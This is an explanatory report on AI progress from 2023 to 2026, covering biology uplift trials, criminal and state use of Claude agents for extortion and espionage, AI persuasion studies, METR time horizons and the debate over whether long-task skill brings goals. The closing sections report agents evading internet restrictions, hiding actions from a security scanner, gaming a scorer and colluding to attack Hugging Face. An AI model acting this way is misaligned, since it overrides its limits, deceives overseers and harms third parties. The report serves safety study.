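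By 2025, leading models were outscoring experts on several biology tests, including troubleshooting tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) investigated whether such models helped beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, none with more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could search the internet, and one could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off.

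The participants worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received no instruction beyond safety training and a lesson in using language models, so they had to find methods and choose materials themselves. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

| | With models | Internet only |
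|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the main measure is one person, which is no evidence that models made people worse and only weak evidence that they made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

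An analysis done afterwards combined all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them. This progress could matter even if they didn't finish, because a real attacker would not have to stop after eight weeks. Models probably gave novices some help, but are unlikely to have more than tripled their chance of success.

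Models that beat experts on tests gave beginners little help, partly because experts write the test questions, using the right technical terms and picking out the relevant details. A beginner with a failing experiment may not know which detail matters, or even that something has gone wrong.

Some of the skill is also hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that does research for the US government, had predicted that a lack of hands-on knowledge, materials and equipment would hold most people back even with AI. The trial supplied the materials and equipment, which makes its low success rates more striking.

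The models also often gave wrong answers on the DNA assembly task. The operator argument assumes that a person can make up for a model's failure to recover from errors. Here the beginners could persist and do the physical work, but they lacked the knowledge to check the models' advice, so neither they nor the models could catch some of the errors.

Hong and colleagues also considered whether the participants used the models badly. About 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image. But participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so encouraging more use might not have helped.

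The trial used models from the middle of 2025, and GPT-5 became available only in the sixth week. Fortune (2025) reported that June that OpenAI already expected some successors of o3 to reach the high-risk tier for biology in its safety framework. Later models might make fewer mistakes, and people might get better at questioning them. The trial also can't show what happens when the operator is a trained biologist who lacks one skill and can tell good advice from bad.

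### Search engines and help with errors

Sceptics of the operator argument say that search engines already supply dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's study supports them, since its researchers found more dangerous biological information online than they had expected. Biological terrorism has nevertheless been rare, which suggests that would-be attackers usually lack something other than information. In the laboratory trial, too, people with only a search engine finished the central tasks about as often as people who also had models.

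The main reply is that a model can respond to a person's particular mistake, while a search engine finds a page written for everyone. ChatGPT helped the New Atlas writer install AutoGPT one error message at a time. A general guide would have been less useful because the writer would have had to work out which part applied.

Criminals have used the same kind of help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes someone who sold ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, for $400 to $1,200 a copy. Anthropic concluded that this person could not have built or repaired the main parts without Claude. It also found North Korean workers in technical jobs at large American companies who could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude. They needed help with each new task, which a search engine could hardly have given them.

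Anthropic had no control group, so it used these people's conversations with Claude to judge what they could have done without it. Its judgements are plausible, since asking for help with every small problem is a fairly clear sign of needing help.

Tailored help seems to work best when the error is already in words. A programmer can paste in an error message, but a beginner in a laboratory has to notice what looks wrong and then describe or photograph it. In mid-2025, the objection about search engines was still fairly strong for novices in biology but already weak for computer crime, where a model could also carry out the work itself.

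### Extortion and espionage

Anthropic disclosed two cases in 2025 that show how people and AI divided such work. In the first, reported in August, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victims paid. According to Anthropic, the criminal targeted at least 17 organisations in about a month, including hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Claude carried out much of the intrusion and helped decide which data to take and how much to demand, but a person directed the operation throughout.

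Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a larger operation, which the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. They chose the targets, approved each escalation and decided what to take.

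In one part of the campaign, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. If each four-hour run took ten minutes of a person's time, one person could in principle supervise about two dozen runs at once. This makes the limit on how many models one person can direct less reassuring.

The scaffold also kept track of each attack across several days, so the operators did not have to work out where they had stopped. They still had to check the results, because Claude exaggerated its findings and, like AutoGPT, sometimes invented them, including passwords that did not work. By 2025, these inventions slowed attacks but did not stop them.

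A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that the methods used in the earlier espionage case had spread to criminals, political activists and lone individuals. AI agents did nearly all the work in a theft that reached about 200 organisations through one software supplier. In a Russian espionage operation, the human operator stepped in mainly to revise the agents' instructions.

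| Cases | What people did | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion, mid-2025 | Directed the operation throughout | Carried out much of the intrusion and helped to set the demands |
| Espionage, September 2025 | Chose targets and approved the main stages; 10–20% of the effort | 80–90% of the tactical work |
| Various, December 2025 to August 2026 | Set targets and reviewed what the agents took | Carried out or coordinated most of the operations |

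The operator's share seems to have shrunk, but the cases involve different people as well as different dates. A state-sponsored group has the resources to build a better scaffold than a lone criminal, and would probably have automated more with the same model. The percentages are Anthropic's estimates, partly inferred from how fast the requests arrived, and no outsider has the data to check them. The 2026 cases are also the most notable ones Anthropic found, so they don't show what a typical criminal does.

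Anthropic found a similar pattern in a broader sample of 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how well they organise AI agents, and no longer in their technical skill. An operator who once had to understand each step may now need only to choose a target, set up the agents and check their results. Agents have also broken into real systems without anyone intending it, but in the cases above a person had chosen to attack.

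### Persuasion

Persuasion needs neither a laboratory nor an agent that can work for hours. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 written conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. Other participants had a neutral chat instead, which showed how much opinions moved without persuasion.

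| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their scores rose by about a point, which could have been chance. Hackenburg and colleagues found nobody clearly more persuasive than the AI.

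The AI's advantage came mostly from how fast it could supply information. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

Accurate claims were hardly more persuasive than inaccurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which were accurate. An operator who doesn't care about the truth would therefore lose little by using a model that makes things up. Invented results can ruin a long task because later steps depend on them, but a short conversation has no such later steps.

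A model can be good at this without long-horizon agency. The experiments included GPT-4o, whose time horizon METR had estimated at under ten minutes. Telling somebody 37 relevant things in 15 minutes depends mainly on knowledge and fluency.

The fourth experiment tested whether people would also act. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

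These effects mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who replied, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

An operator might make up for this by repeating the conversations, since a model can hold thousands at once, but these experiments did not test repeated persuasion. The participants were also paid, whereas a campaign would have to reach people and keep them reading long messages from a stranger for about 15 minutes without paying them.

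## 2025 to 2026: how far the gap has closed

METR's time horizons, the best-known measure of how reliably agents complete long tasks, have risen from a few minutes to at least half a day since GPT-4. Records of agents' everyday work at OpenAI and Google suggest much shorter horizons, especially when an agent has to succeed most of the time. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a time horizon depends heavily on whose time is measured and how often the agent is allowed to fail.

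### How METR measures a time horizon

METR calculates a horizon in five steps:

1. *Choose the tasks.* The January 2026 version has 228 tasks. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result.
2. *Time skilled people.* METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one slow person. Times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes give 60, while an ordinary average would give 70. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.
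3. *Run the agent.* The agent attempts each task six times, with limits on time and tokens. Reviewers then look for reward hacking, which means getting the score without really doing the task.
4. *Fit a curve.* METR fits a logistic curve, which slopes down from near 100% success on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones.
5. *Read off the horizon.* The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

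Because METR works with the logarithm of task length, its curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^b must equal one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/b). The two horizons are further apart when the curve is flatter.

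Two models from 2025 show why the steepness matters. On METR's older tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025). Claude Opus 4.5's horizons were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. These figures imply a steepness of about 0.8 for GPT-5 and 0.6 for Opus 4.5. The resulting curves give both models just under 90% success on a ten-minute task, but on a twenty-hour task they give GPT-5 15% and Opus 4.5 30%. Opus 4.5's longer 50% horizon therefore came from doing better on long tasks and is not evidence of greater reliability on short ones.

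### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

The table gives METR's estimates on its newer tasks. METR published the figures for models up to Opus 4.5 in January 2026. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee, and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from the Faster, Please! piece *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | METR's interval |
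|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
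| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | Roughly 16 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

In March 2026 METR corrected the regularisation in its fitting, which pulls estimates away from extreme values, so the January figures for recent models are somewhat too high. Cutting Opus 4.5's horizon by 20%, the largest reduction METR found, would give about 4 hours 15 minutes, still well inside its interval. Lee reported the Opus 4.6 figure after the correction, so the rise between the two models was probably a little larger than the table suggests.

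Even people who work on these measurements underestimated the pace. A METR employee made forecasts for 2026 on January 14 and thought a month later that the ones for software were much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*).

Growth looks faster when the calculation starts later:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
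| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The measured growth rate also depends on the tasks. With METR's older tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, or about tenfold growth a year. The newer tasks lowered GPT-4's measured horizon by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so measured growth between the two models became faster even though neither model had changed.

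In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, using code written mostly by AI, to see how much the uncertainty in the human times matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For example, if every task took people twice as long as METR thought, every horizon would double but the rate of growth would stay the same.

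The trend could still be distorted if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. Their times would then be too short, and recent models would get too little credit for solving those tasks. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check this. Separately, correcting for people who tried a task and failed raised horizons by 28 to 47%. METR, however, thinks its times are probably too long for a professional who already knows the project.

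The subjects of the tasks also affect the measured horizon. In METR's earlier set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task between two and four hours long. *How to game the METR plot* notes that there were only six such tasks, mostly from cybersecurity contests, and suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training the model in a dangerous skill. If so, a developer could raise its models' measured horizon considerably by training them on such contests, even if they got no better at other long tasks.

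By the spring of 2026, METR had too few tasks that the best models could not do. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could be small or very large. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's attempt to extend its measurements. According to Newsroom America, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it thinks would take people far longer than the old ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

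### Knowledge over the same period

GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU left little room for later models to improve, so researchers needed harder tests of knowledge. One is GPQA Diamond, whose multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics are meant to be hard even for people with doctorates who can search the web. The next table lists the best scores of each period alongside METR's horizon for a leading model.

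| Period | Horizon of a leading model | Best scores on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4, 3.5 minutes | Barely above chance |
| December 2024 | o1, about 40 minutes | About 75% |
| August to October 2025 | GPT-5, 3.6 hours | About 85% |

TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* gives the 2023 result and also reports that o1 was the first model to beat human experts. The later scores come from *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl. Those scores are for leading models in general, which may not be the models in the middle column.

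GPT-4's knowledge was therefore broader than it was deep. GPT-4 could pass exams in many subjects, but on the hardest science questions the best models of 2023 did little better than guess. Knowledge and agency then improved together. Between the last two rows, the share of wrong answers fell from 25% to 15% and the horizon became about five times as long. These changes aren't directly comparable, because only the test score has a maximum. Leading models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, rose from 5% to 25% during 2025, so they still had more to learn.

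### Training on results that a computer can check

Training on tasks that a computer can check probably explains much of both improvements. For example, a developer might give a model a buggy program and a set of tests that it fails. The model spends an hour reading files, changing code and running commands, and then a computer runs the tests. The developer collects many such attempts and adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions in the successful ones more likely.

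Some successful attempts include a mistake that the model noticed and fixed. These attempts earn the full reward, while attempts in which the model ignored a mistake usually earn nothing. The training therefore encourages error recovery without anyone defining it or writing examples of it. As the model improves, it sometimes succeeds at longer tasks, and the developer can then train it on those as well.

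Bengio and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that developers now trained all the major general-purpose models this way to improve their reasoning. They added that the year's gains had come largely without bigger training runs, so extra pretraining was probably not the main cause. The faster growth in horizons since 2024 fits the same explanation, because o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, appeared late that year.

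*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' compute spending. A developer that spends 1% of its budget on this training can increase the amount tenfold by taking a little from everything else, but one that spends half can increase it only about as fast as the whole budget grows. No slowdown had clearly appeared by November 2026, though after the spring METR's old tasks were too easy to reveal a modest one.

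If checkable results drove the rise, agents should have improved less at work where success is hard to define or takes months to confirm. Data from inside AI companies partly support this prediction, with one exception.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI tracks how often agents finish its researchers' tasks without help. These are requests that come up in the course of research, and nobody designed them to be fair or easy to grade. In its November 2026 report, OpenAI gave these estimates:

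| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied widely by type of work. The next table combines figures from OpenAI's report and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. It mixes broad categories with particular tasks, so some rows may overlap.

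| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The last row is an exception, because reinforcement learning has worked best in programming. Code that serves a finished model to users has to be fast and fit into a very large existing system, and a simple test may not check for speed or fit. But communication is even harder to check automatically, and agents did well at it. The kinds of work may also differ in average length, which would affect their success rates. The table therefore shows that ability is uneven, but gives only mixed support to the idea that ease of checking explains why.

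OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. TechRadar reports that researchers still have to check the results, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting. In an earlier report, described in eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed a human to intervene at least once.

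The data have limits. OpenAI made the estimates itself. Researchers may avoid giving agents tasks that seem hopeless, which would raise the success rate, or they may hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Data from other companies are scarce. Google has published a similar chart for a single period. Anthropic has released less, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative when preparing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

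### Naam's case against the graphs

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses the company data to argue that benchmark horizons badly misrepresent what agents can do. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

Naam compares these with horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon roughly doubled with every five points on the index, and this pattern can be used to estimate horizons for newer models that METR has not tested. Naam finds the resulting estimates 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's. He estimates that the original AI 2027 scenario was off by a factor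 of more than 100.

AI 2027's forecasts were much more accurate on METR's own benchmark. In 2025, a commenter on tdo's post called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against the scenario's fastest curve, which reached four hours by the end of that year. Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026, so the curve was only a few months early. He objects that success on the benchmark doesn't carry over to research.

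### How a working week becomes 16 minutes

Naam also discusses an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, that the best agents can complete tasks that take a person 30 to 40 hours. Todd extrapolated this from Anthropic's internal capability index. His estimate is far longer than the 16-minute figure for how long an agent can be trusted, but several differences between the two figures explain most of the gap.

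| Change | Approximate horizon afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: Todd's estimate, presumably at 50% success | 30–40 hours |
| Require 80% success | 9 hours |
| Count the time of someone who knows the work well | 50 minutes |
| Use real requests instead of benchmark tasks | 16 minutes |

The nine-hour figure is Naam's 16 minutes multiplied by 33, which gives back the benchmark estimate he was criticising. The 35-hour figure is about four times as long, the same as the ratio between Mythos Preview's 50% and 80% horizons.

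The second change is whose time is measured. METR times people who are new to each task and have to work out how everything fits together. Naam reports an estimate that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. A fault that takes a new contractor nine hours to find might take the engineer who wrote the program 50 minutes. If OpenAI estimates how long its tasks would take its own researchers, its figures are closer to the engineer's time.

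The difference between tidy tasks and real requests would have to account for the remaining factor of about three. METR's follow-up work supports a drop of this kind, since agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program tested it. Code can pass every test and still be unusable because it lacks documentation or breaks a convention the team relies on.

These factors are rough estimates. Ten is the high end for the specialist's advantage, and if the true figure is three, real requests must account for a factor of ten. The starting point is also an extrapolation, and an error in it may explain part of the gap. Still, an agent could have a 50% chance of completing a clearly specified week-long programming job and fail at one in five of the 15-minute requests that researchers make.

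OpenAI's figures give nearly the same answer by a different method. If we place each October success rate at the middle of its range and draw METR's kind of curve through the two points, the 50% horizon is about 2 hours 15 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes. The March figures give a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes.

| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March | October |
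|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A curve drawn through two points is unreliable, and the 80% figures are far below two hours, where the data begin. If the pattern is right, Naam is correct that progress on dependable work has been slow, but he understates progress on work where a 50% success rate is enough. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which isn't much slower than on METR's benchmark. Opus 4.5 had shown the same pattern, doing better than GPT-5 on long tasks and about the same on short ones.

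### Judgment where feedback is slow

Witkin criticizes what people conclude from METR's graph, which he says they share to suggest that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That conclusion requires progress on software to carry over to jobs that involve other people, limited resources and expensive mistakes, conditions that METR's tasks mostly leave out. METR largely agrees. It says that even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, and it expects horizons across economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

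His criticism applies less to METR's November update, which tests some work that depends on judgment. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, which cites MIT Technology Review, the researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is often critical of benchmarks, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

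Designing an evaluation gives a model little feedback to learn from. A bug in the code appears as soon as someone runs it, but it may take months to find out that an evaluation measures the wrong thing. The philosophy result needs a different explanation. A model can score an argument in one reply, so its failure there looks more like limited understanding than a failure of long-horizon agency.

METR has also tested whether agents can make research progress more cheaply than people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would make the same improvement. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. By March 2026, participants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to around two.

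People needed roughly 16 hours of work to gain each further 1% of speed, which comes to about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Even the best agent was cheaper than a person only for projects worth up to about 22 hours of human work. Beyond that, extra money achieved more when spent on people. METR considers the human cost very uncertain because it relies on interviews with two participants and an AI model's estimates. The agents also started late in the contest, after participants had made most of the easy improvements.

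Slow feedback is less likely to explain this result, because an agent can time each training run within minutes. People spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so choosing what to try next was much of the work. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas usable in principle but found many unoriginal. Agents can run out of good ideas even when they are persistent and get quick, exact feedback.

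### The part of the gap that remains

In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* described agents' main weakness as stringing actions together, more than lacking the skill or knowledge for single steps. Agents have since overcome much of that weakness on self-contained software tasks. GPT-4 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a professional minutes, while models three years later succeeded as often on tasks that take more than a day.

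Dependability has improved far less. A person who gives an agent a four-hour task at OpenAI can still expect it to fail more often than it succeeds, and may have to look closely to tell whether it succeeded. Agents are also weak at judging what is worth doing. Counting this weakness as part of the original gap assumes that GPT-4 had the necessary knowledge and only failed to act on it, but the results on evaluation design and philosophy suggest that some of the knowledge was missing too.

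METR also wrote in March 2025 that agents could not reliably work as remote executive assistants, a job close to organising the conference. OpenAI's 69% for communication suggests that agents are now much better at the emails. But if agents' 80% horizon on real requests is about 15 minutes, a person should still read the contract before the agent signs it.

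## Whether ability at long tasks brings goals of its own

Someone who reads a contract before an agent signs it is looking for mistakes, and usually assumes the agent is at least trying to organise the conference they asked for. In November 2023, AI safety researchers argued about whether that assumption would hold once agents could do long tasks well, or whether such agents would have goals of their own. The agents of that year were too clumsy to settle the question. In July 2026, hundreds of more persistent agents attacked a company's computers while trying to pass a test.

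### Soares on wanting and obstacles

By late 2023, critics argued that GPT-4 was very capable but did not seem to have goals, so people who expected advanced AI to have them should change their minds.

Nate Soares, a longtime colleague of Yudkowsky, replied on LessWrong with *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He argued that language models were bad at long tasks and showed little sign of wanting anything, and that these were "more-or-less the same fact". He expected models to show more signs of wanting things as they improved at long tasks.

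Soares meant wanting in what he called the "behaviorist sense", in which a system wants an outcome if it keeps steering back towards it whatever gets in the way. This definition leaves open whether the system feels anything. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Earlier writers had defined intelligence as success at reaching goals, whereas Soares was making a claim about what long tasks require.

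His argument has three steps:

1. A long task means bringing about a particular result in a world too complicated to predict, so something will go wrong along the way.
2. A system that drifts to a new target whenever something goes wrong will not reliably reach any target.
3. A system that does succeed must therefore be good at noticing obstacles, getting past them and returning to the same target, which is wanting in the behaviorist sense.

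In the conference example, the assistant has to change its plans to fit the speaker's date while still working toward a conference. This kind of error recovery nearly meets Soares's definition. He admitted that the link seemed "almost tautological" to him.

He also claimed, with even less argument, that the system's target need not be the one people trained it for. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people ended up wanting good meals and friends, and later invented birth control. An AI might similarly end up with a mix of goals that had merely gone along with success in training. Such a system would treat somebody trying to shut it down as one more obstacle. Most of the danger comes from this mismatch in goals, because an agent that stubbornly pursues exactly what its user wants is much less alarming.

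### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, agreed that more powerful systems would be more likely to want things, but thought Soares had overstated the link with long tasks. A model that is good at working out which action would get the most X may be just as good at doing so for Y. If it pursues whatever the prompt names and adapts when obstacles appear, it wants things by Soares's definition, but the user can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. Christiano called it a "sleight of hand" to define wanting as finishing a long task and then conclude that an AI that wants something will undermine its safety tests.

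He predicted instead that a system trained to get high reward in many situations is especially likely to want reward, or something that regularly went along with reward in training. He expected this tendency to grow with general competence rather than with ability at long tasks in particular. Since models were already doing longer tasks without obvious goals of their own, he thought Soares should have changed his views somewhat.

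Another commenter used one of Soares's own examples, a chess program. Soares had said that the program wants to win in the behaviorist sense, because it reaches checkmate however the opponent plays. The commenter pointed out that the program does nothing if someone tips over the board, so either this kind of wanting is harmless or a system can plan many moves ahead without wanting anything. A defender replied that the program wants to win only within the small world it can perceive, and that a model trained on everything people have written has a much larger world.

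Kokotajlo agreed with Soares but narrowed the claim. He thought wanting came in degrees, and that a language model in a scaffold like AutoGPT already had a little of it. He considered it a separate question whether people would be able to see and control what such systems wanted.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, described how a system might finish a long project without any long-term goal. In his example, a person reviews each hour of its work and rates how useful the actions seem for a six-month project. The model might learn to care only about the next rating, like an employee who wants the boss's approval and has no interest in the company's plans. Greenblatt also argued that the agents of 2023 were fairly safe because people had written the prompts that kept them on target and could read their reasoning. He warned that this would no longer hold if most of their ability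 came from reinforcement learning, which accounted for a good deal of it by 2026.

One critic of Soares predicted that AI could do long tasks, such as writing a novel with foreshadowing, without "general, cross-situational goal-directedness". He gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI novels would win at least half of blind comparisons with novels picked at random from a bookshop. If they did, he was 85% confident that a system "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could write them. This second forecast is impossible to score because he did not know how to define "tool-like" in a way that Soares would accept. Another commenter replied that how to define it was almost the whole disagreement.

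### What each side should expect to see

Nobody in the exchange agreed on a test, but their arguments imply some.

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Soares: skill at long tasks brings persistence against obstacles | Better agents get past limits that stopped earlier ones | Agents finish long tasks but stop when someone blocks them |
| Soares: the target will differ from the one people chose, and the agent will defend it | Agents pursue something nobody asked for and resist correction | Agents drop a goal when the user changes it |
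| Christiano: the prompt can set the goal | One model pursues whatever its users ask for | Agents depart from the prompt to serve another aim |
| Christiano: trained models come to want reward | Agents care about the score more than the work | Agents give up their score for something else |
| The critic: long tasks do not need goals that persist across situations | A capable model's aims change completely with its task | The same aim appears in many unrelated tasks |

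### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes an internal model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Earlier models that ran into a security restriction "would simply stop and return to the user", but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

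In one test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest that METR also used. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions say to post results publicly on GitHub, so the model spent an hour getting past the restrictions on its internet access and posted them there. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised its actions and wrote in its comments and reasoning that it was avoiding the scanner.

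The NanoGPT case is weak evidence of a goal of the model's own, since the model was following an instruction, though the wrong one. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept the model within its limits for longer. So forgetting may explain some of the misbehaviour, but not the scanner case, where the avoidance was deliberate.

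### The attack on Hugging Face

A larger incident had already happened that month. From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. They were supposed to work in isolation, but on July 8 some of them found a way to leave each other messages. On July 11 they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face locked them out on July 13.

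Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is the researcher who argued with Kokotajlo in 2023. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI called highly persistent, and most of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The investigators do not say how many agents were launched on each model, so these shares don't show which model's agents were more likely to attack.

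ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the way the task requires. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the answers, but thought an automated scorer would read their records and reject any answer obtained improperly. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have passed immediately by submitting their answers. Instead, they spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked.

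The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gave the first reported motive, stealing solutions to the tasks. Platformer corrected its own account of the motive after the investigation. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasons written in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several reasons.

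| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

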